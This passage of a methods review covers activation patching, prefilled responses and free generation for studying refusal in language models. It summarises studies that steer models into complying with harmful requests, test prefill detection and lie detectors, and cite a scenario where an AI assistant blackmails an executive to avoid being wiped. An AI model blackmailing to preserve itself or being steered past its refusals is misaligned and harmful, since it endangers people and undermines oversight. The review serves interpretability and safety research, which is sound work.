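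### The model may react to inserted words

A model can also treat forced text as something it didn't write. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey showed the models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced a random word as the answer. When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that word, the models typically replied that it was an accident.

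Lindsey then added a vector for the forced word to the activations at the sentence, before the answer. Over 50 random pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 called the answer an accident less often and sometimes made up a reason for having said the word. Lindsey used vectors for an unrelated word to control for the effect of intervening at all. Adding the vector after the forced word, at the question about it, did not have a similar effect.

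A patch at the prompt positions has the same form as this experiment, since it changes what comes before a forced answer. If the donor run was about to give the foil, the patch may make the foil fit the plan in the model's activations. Part of this effect comes from a cause of the foil behaviour, but a patch that only brings in the foil's topic could have the same effect.

G. and Lindsey used patching to study such reports. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a prompt and then state whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. For the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 when the user hadn't specified the topic. They then replaced the stored keys and values at the user's words with those from a prompt that did specify the topic. The probability dropped below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16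 for the fifth.

The patch worked even when applied only after the answer was finished. Its effect can be split into two parts, one along the directions that represent surprise and entropy and one containing everything else. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect. A model's statement about a prefill therefore seems to come from a different mechanism than its loss of certainty after one. A model that never mentions the forced text may still predict the following words differently because of it.

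#### Detecting a prefill and resisting it

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured the two reactions separately. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. Then they inserted text arguing for one of the options. *Detection* means the model says, when asked, that the text was not its own. *Resistance* means its final answer differs from the option the text argued for.

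Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of prefills that opposed its usual preference, depending on where the researchers inserted the text, and it never flagged its own responses. Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). The table shows how often Opus 4.5 showed one without the other.

| Inserted text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
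|---|---|---|
| First 25 or so words of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Part of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

In the first row, which is the case closest to a forced alternative response, the model often flagged the text when asked but went along with it anyway.

Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the inserted reasoning. When another model rephrased the reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. Resistance depended mainly on content. The odds that a model would resist were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when the text opposed its usual preference as when the text matched that preference.

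The distortion is less serious for refusals than it may seem. A model may assign low probability to a forced compliant answer mostly because the answer is compliant. A component that causes this is part of how the model refuses, so it should get a high score. The score is misleading only to the extent that the low probability comes from the answer's style or origin.

How researchers ask about tampering also matters. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) points out that yes-or-no questions draw too many yeses, and instead looks at how models react to corrupted answers when they aren't asked about tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tells models in advance that someone may edit their reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that such a warning increases detection and resistance, but also false alarms. When they replaced a turn in a conversation and simply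 asked models to continue, the models almost never objected.

Researchers don't warn or question the model when they compute a patching score, so the detection rates from unprompted tests are more relevant. Both sets of detection results also come from far larger models than the 2 to 14 billion parameter models in the two patching studies of forced responses. The entropy effect is close to zero at 2 billion parameters, so the reaction to forced text may be a small problem for the existing studies but a larger one for anyone who repeats them on bigger models.

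#### Giving both texts the same origin

The best control is to make the fact foreign too. A researcher can have another model rewrite the refusal and the compliant answer in the same style, then score the rewritten pair. In this invented example, a patch only weakens the reaction to unfamiliar style:

| Text | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Refusal in the model's own words | 0 |
| Refusal rewritten by another model | +4 |
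| Compliant answer rewritten by another model | +4 |

Comparing the compliant answer with the model's own refusal gives a patch effect of +4, while comparing it with the rewritten refusal gives 0. Using the rewritten refusal also removes much of the fact's advantage in naturalness, but the score no longer explains the exact words the model wrote.

Small formatting errors are also worth checking for. In one test by Wang and colleagues, the evaluation software had inserted hidden tags into another model's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed the results. An extra space or a missing marker at the start of a forced reply could have a similar effect.

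#### Edited reasoning and resampled reasoning

There is good evidence that inserted text can have less effect than text the model would have written in the same place. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive who plans to wipe it is having an affair. They tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the models' reasoning.

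Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's reasoning on another run. For comparison, the researchers sampled many next sentences from the model at that exact point and kept those with the intended meaning. Most of the inserted sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The resampled ones changed it much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

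The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion. There, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones. It changed its plan after 64.7% and 67.4% respectively. So models often took up an inserted thought at first, but this rarely changed what they finally did.

Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones. This suggests that a sentence's fit with the preceding text matters more than whether the model wrote it. A resampled sentence may also be more specific to the situation than "But I'm not sure", so some of its advantage could come from its content.

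Macar and colleagues' result applies to patching scores only by analogy, because they changed text and counted outcomes, whereas patching changes activations and measures the likelihood of a fixed text. But their result does show that a model's behaviour after a forced sentence can be a poor guide to the role such a thought plays when the model produces it itself.

#### Tools trained on off-policy text

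Researchers have also asked whether off-policy training data harms tools that interpret a model or detect lies, with mixed results. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains models to answer questions about activations. Replacing web text with the studied model's own reasoning in part of the training data modestly raised a benchmark score, from 0.244 to 0.274 averaged over three training runs.

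Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested the idea that earlier lie detectors had failed because they learned from lies the model would not tell. They collected lies that models told on their own in 12 settings, then fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors improved from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data. On other kinds they reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained detector.

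Using the model's own text therefore did not solve the problem. The detectors seem to have learned features specific to each setting rather than features of lying in general, much as a patching score can reflect a difference in topic between two prompts. Because the detectors are classifiers trained on labelled text, the results are only weak evidence of how likelihoods respond to a patch. They do suggest that on-policy text does not necessarily fix a weak comparison.

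### Why researchers use forced text anyway

The main alternative is to patch the model, let it write, and count how often it refuses. This measures the behaviour directly but takes a lot of computation. Macar and colleagues, who used 100 continuations for every sentence they studied, name this as the main limitation of resampling. Forcing a response takes one pass through the network, whereas writing one takes a step for every token, and the difference adds up when there are 1,600 heads to compare.

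Forced scores are also deterministic, apart from small numerical errors. Every head is scored on the same two texts, so a difference between two heads cannot come from random sampling. Using the same texts also makes many distortions matter less in a ranking. A distortion such as the foil's odd style changes the order only if it affects some heads' scores more than others.

Forced text helps most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a patch makes compliance ten times as likely, from one response in 3,000 to one in 300. A researcher who sampled 100 responses from the patched model would see no compliance about 70% of the time. If the chosen foil also becomes ten times as likely, its log-likelihood rises by 2.3 nats, which the researcher can measure immediately with a forced run. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for using prefills in safety testing, where prefills put a model into states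 that would hardly ever arise naturally.

Finally, a forced score has a gradient, which attribution patching needs. A count of sampled refusals can't be differentiated directly, so the gradient has to be estimated from many samples, and the estimates tend to be noisy.

These advantages are greatest in the first search through a model, when there are too many components to test any other way. Random patches, irrelevant foils, resampled continuations and rewritten facts would multiply the computation needed to score 1,600 heads, so researchers can leave these controls until they have a short list. For the top 20 heads, it is practical to run the controls and also to test each patch by having the model generate its own responses.

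## Checking the score against freely generated responses

A patched model's freely generated response may not match the forced score, even if the score contains no error, as the invented example below shows. Each behaviour in the example has only one wording to keep the arithmetic simple, so the margin is the log of the ratio of two percentages.

| Run | Refuses | Complies | Does something else | Patch effect |
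|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 90% | 5% | 5% | |
| Weak shift | 70% | 25% | 5% | +1.86 |
| Both fall | 2% | 1% | 97% | +2.20 |
| Third response wins | 2% | 10% | 88% | +4.50 |
| Real switch | 10% | 85% | 5% | +5.03 |

All four patches move the margin towards compliance. After the weak shift, the margin is still below zero, so a model that always picks the most likely response still refuses, but one that samples at random complies five times as often as before. When the probabilities of refusal and compliance both fall, compliance is rarer than without a patch, yet the measured effect is larger than for the weak shift. When a third response wins, the margin crosses zero and compliance doubles, but the model usually does something else, such as asking a question.

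### Requiring the two answers to hold enough probability

*Test, then Route* guards against the last two problems. It studies rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and tests whether a patch flips the answer. A patch counts as a flip only if "dog" and "cat" have a combined probability of at least 30%. In the example above, this threshold would exclude the patch that lowers both responses (3%) and the one that promotes a third response (12%).

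The study tested the safeguard by patching in a random vector of the same length as a real activation. In Gemma-3-4B, with English prompts and the safeguard applied, random vectors flipped about 2% of answers. Activations from an unrelated prompt flipped about 4%, and activations from a prompt with a number on the other side of the threshold flipped nearly all.

A threshold of 0.30 is lenient. A patch that leaves "cat" with 16%, "dog" with 14% and some other word with 70% still counts as a flip to "cat". Reporting the combined probability of "cat" and "dog" alongside the flips would reveal such cases.

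The threshold doesn't work directly for whole responses, because any one written-out refusal may have a tiny probability even if the model always refuses. A researcher can instead apply it to the first token, using a set of typical openings for each behaviour. Patch A from the earlier worked example would fail, because the two openings together have only 14% of the probability. If the fact and the foil share an opening, the threshold applies at the first token where they differ. For freely generated responses, the equivalent figure is the share that a judge can classify as either refusal or compliance.

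### A precedent from preference training

Work on preference training had already shown that the gap between two responses' log-likelihoods can grow while both responses become less likely. In direct preference optimisation, developers train a model on pairs of responses by widening this gap in favour of the preferred response. Several groups noticed that both responses often became less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and trace which other responses gain the lost probability.

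They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Similarly, after training on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests in one benchmark, down from 74.4%.

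Part of their explanation also applies to patching. A model computes the logit of token $v$ by multiplying its final hidden state by a vector $W_v$ for that token. If a patch adds $\delta$ to the final hidden state, then, leaving aside the normalisation before the output, the changes are

$$\Delta z_v = W_v \cdot \delta, \qquad E = (W_g - W_f) \cdot \delta,$$

where $g$ and $f$ are one-token answers. When the two answers have similar meanings, their vectors are similar too, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The remaining direction may fit a third token better than it fits the foil.

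Suppose the vectors are (5, 1) for "No", (5, −1) for "Never" and (−5, 3) for "Yes". A patch that adds (0, 1) raises the logit of "No" by 1 and "Yes" by 3, and lowers the logit of "Never" by 1. With "No" as the foil, the patch effect is +2, but the logit of "Yes" rises the most.

The analogy is limited because training adjusts the whole model to widen the margin, whereas a patch only copies in activations from another run. But picking the top few of 1,600 heads by their margins also selects for the margin alone. Razin and colleagues found that removing the pairs with the most similar internal representations prevented the loss of refusals. This is a reason to be careful when patching with foils that are close to the fact, such as a deflection when the fact is a refusal.

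### Likelihood compared with generated text

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example of a multiple-choice result that did not hold when the model wrote freely. They told Llama 2 7B Chat that it was not controllable, then steered it towards accepting changes from its users. The model chose "Yes" when asked in a multiple-choice format whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. When asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

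Their second example has the reverse problem: a real change doesn't show in the text. They steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The forced opening ended with "I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter", choosing to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "immediate", "shorter" and "short" together had 0.55. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words expressed a short-term preference. Sampling several responses instead of one would probably have revealed the change.

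Pres and colleagues therefore recommend scoring whole continuations. They took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write two continuations of each, one showing the target behaviour and one opposing it. They measured the change in each continuation's log-likelihood separately. In the table, a positive figure is always the desired result. The figures cover the quarter of each group where the unsteered model least favoured the target behaviour.

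| Steering towards | Rise in matching continuations | Fall in opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Accepting changes | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Short-term thinking | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Steering towards short-term thinking made both kinds of continuation less likely. A margin would combine the two figures into a gain of 0.03 and hide the fact that both likelihoods fell. Pres and colleagues rescaled the steered and unsteered likelihoods separately, so the figures are not in nats and their sizes are hard to interpret.

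These experiments support reporting the two likelihoods separately. They do not establish how well the likelihood of whole continuations predicts behaviour, because Pres and colleagues compared scores with generated text only in single examples. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's continuations may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write, but consider this less serious because they measure changes in likelihood. However, as with any off-policy text, the likelihood of these continuations still has more room to rise than that of text Llama 2 would write itself.

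The more recent *Where to Steer* (2026) still relies on this kind of score, measuring steering towards truthful and safe responses by the difference between the summed log-probabilities of two responses. It also has a language model judge the fluency, repetition and coherence of generated text. These ratings can show whether steering has damaged the model's writing, but not whether it has made the writing safer or more truthful.

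In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested steering on four models and seven behaviours. The main score was one answer's share of the combined probability of two multiple-choice answers. This score excludes all other responses, so the patch in the first table that promotes a third response would score 83%. Gains on the questions used to choose the settings had a rank correlation of 0.945 with gains on new questions, but the effects carried over unevenly to open-ended responses. A score can therefore be very consistent across new questions in the same format and still be a poor guide to what the model writes.

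Results from one model may not apply to another either. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested two steering methods, both based on activation patching, on up to 36 models, with tasks such as finding antonyms and translating words. The methods had worked on the few models in the original studies, but their performance varied greatly across the larger set.

### How teacher forcing inflated success in model editing

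The most detailed comparison of forced and free responses comes from *model editing*, which changes a learned fact in a model without retraining it from scratch. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers, then tested it like an ordinary question-answering system. On average, only 38.5% of the edits succeeded.

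Teacher forcing explains only part of this gap. The earlier tests also used the same prompt for editing and testing, cut the output to the length of the correct answer, and gave credit for partly correct answers. To separate these causes, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions. The table shows five editing methods, tested with task instructions in the prompt. The first two columns give the share of answer tokens that matched, and the last two give the share of answers a language model judged correct.

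| Method | Teacher forcing | Free writing | Free writing, cut to answer length | Free writing until the model stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 94% | 80% | 75% | 53% |
| ROME | 93% | 85% | 78% | 56% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 79% | 70% | 53% |
| GRACE | 41% | 4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| WISE | 84% | 59% | 48% | 11% |

Switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered the scores by 8 to 38 percentage points. Teacher forcing replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next, so a model that gets only the first of four tokens wrong can still score 75%. In free generation, the wrong first token may lead to a completely different answer.

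The sequence log-likelihood is less vulnerable to this problem. If the four tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, each of the last three is the model's most likely token, but the probability of the complete answer is only 0.7%. The averaged margin and scores that omit the opening give the unlikely first token little or no weight, so using them is more likely to repeat the mistake of the editing studies.

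Cutting the output short mattered even more. When the models had no task instructions, letting them write until they stopped lowered every method's score by more than 40 percentage points. They often gave the right answer and then repeated it, drifted off the subject or contradicted themselves. One model correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that the day ended at noon on April 2nd.

The likelihood of a forced refusal also does not show what the model would write after the last scored token, which could be harmful. Including the end-of-turn token in the score helps, but only for that one refusal.

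Despite these results, researchers still use teacher forcing to test edits, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) notes.

### Freezing attention during free generation

One conclusion from forced responses held up well when the model wrote freely. Cheng and colleagues found that almost none of the most important edges for refusal steering led to attention queries or keys. If this is right, steering should still work when the vector cannot change where attention heads read from.

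To test this, they ran the model twice on the text so far at every step of generation. They ran it first without steering and stored its attention scores. They then ran it with steering, replaced its attention scores with the stored ones, and picked the most likely next token. In a second test, they froze the value side instead, so that steering could not change what the heads copied.

The table shows how often the models complied. Steering aimed to make them refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones.

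| Model | Requests | No steering | Steering | Attention scores frozen | Value side frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmless | 99% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harmful | 0% | 80% | 74% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmless | 100% | 3% | 14% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful | 2% | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Harmless | 99.5% | 2% | 7% | 49% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Harmful | 4% | 83% | 70% | 33% |

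Freezing the attention scores reduced steering performance by an average of 8.83 percentage points, compared with 64.00 points for freezing the value side.

The way Cheng and colleagues judged responses probably exaggerates how much steering is lost by freezing either the attention scores or the value side. For harmless requests, they counted a response as compliant if it contained none of twelve phrases such as "I cannot", so nonsense counted as compliance. For harmful requests, they counted a response as compliant only if a safety classifier found unsafe content, so nonsense counted as a failure to comply. In both cases, damage to the model looks like a loss of steering. This strengthens the evidence that freezing attention scores weakens steering only slightly, but some of the loss from freezing the value side may be damage to the model.

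The test confirms a conclusion about a whole class of connections, which is easier to get right than a ranking of individual heads. The number of important edges of each kind predicted behaviour less well. About three times as many of Gemma's 100 highest-ranked edges led to MLPs as to attention values, but removing the vector's direct effect on attention values changed Gemma's compliance rates by an average of 47.5 points, compared with 26 points for its direct effect on MLPs. The edge counts and the changes in compliance are not fully comparable, because the edges also carry indirect effects.

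### Patching while the model writes

The same step-by-step procedure can test any patch. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls it *dynamic activation patching* and uses it to compare models before and after safety training.

1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the other model on the same text, with those activations patched in.
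3. Add the patched model's next token to the text and repeat.

To find the neurons, they forced the same responses on both models instead of using this procedure, and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. They then patched the top 20,000, which made up 3% to 6% of the neurons in versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. Patching random neurons instead, with as many in each layer as in the top 20,000, had no effect on safety.

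Chen and colleagues report that the patch recovered over 90% of the safety-trained models' performance, which seems to compare the safety scores themselves. As a share of the gap between the model's score before patching and the safety-trained model's score, the recovery was 102% for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. The same calculation gives 71% to 82% on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, so the patch also works on new requests, though less completely.

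This method measures the behaviour itself and needs no foil, but it still involves off-policy text because the donor model has to process the patched model's words. If the patched model has begun to comply, the safety-trained donor's activations may reflect a switch from complying to refusing, which would rarely be needed in its own responses.

The method also takes much more computation. Ranking 1,600 heads on 50 prompts would require 80,000 responses. At 128 tokens each, that is about 10 million tokens, and every token needs both a donor run and a patched run.

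A person or a model must then judge the responses. Chen and colleagues used a model trained to score harmfulness, so their results depend on which responses that model scores as harmful. A judge can also mistake degenerate text for successful steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces such text and that a judge may, for example, count nonsense as hallucination. The paper therefore has the judge rate the text on two separate scales.

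### A short protocol

The following results are worth reporting for each head on the short list.

1. **Both likelihood terms.** Give the changes in the fact and the foil in nats, as well as the patch effect. If both fall, look for the response that gained probability.
2. **The cumulative curve.** Plot it separately for the fact and the foil.
3. **Several foils.** Use different wordings of the same behaviour, and include at least one on the same subject as the fact. Report the spread of the results as well as their average.
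4. **A random-patch control.** Patch random heads from the same layers. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) does this for neurons in models that accept images and text. It patches 300 control neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. Raj adds a stricter control for steering, using directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real one.
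5. **A sample of free responses.** Let the model write with the patch, without it and with a random patch, on prompts that played no part in the ranking. Have a judge sort the responses into refusal, compliance and anything else, rate their fluency separately, and check some of them by hand.

The sample needs to be large enough to detect the expected change. If a patch lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 70%, the difference is about 3.7 standard errors with 100 responses in each condition, but only 1.6 with 20. If none of 100 responses comply, the true compliance rate could still be as high as 3%.
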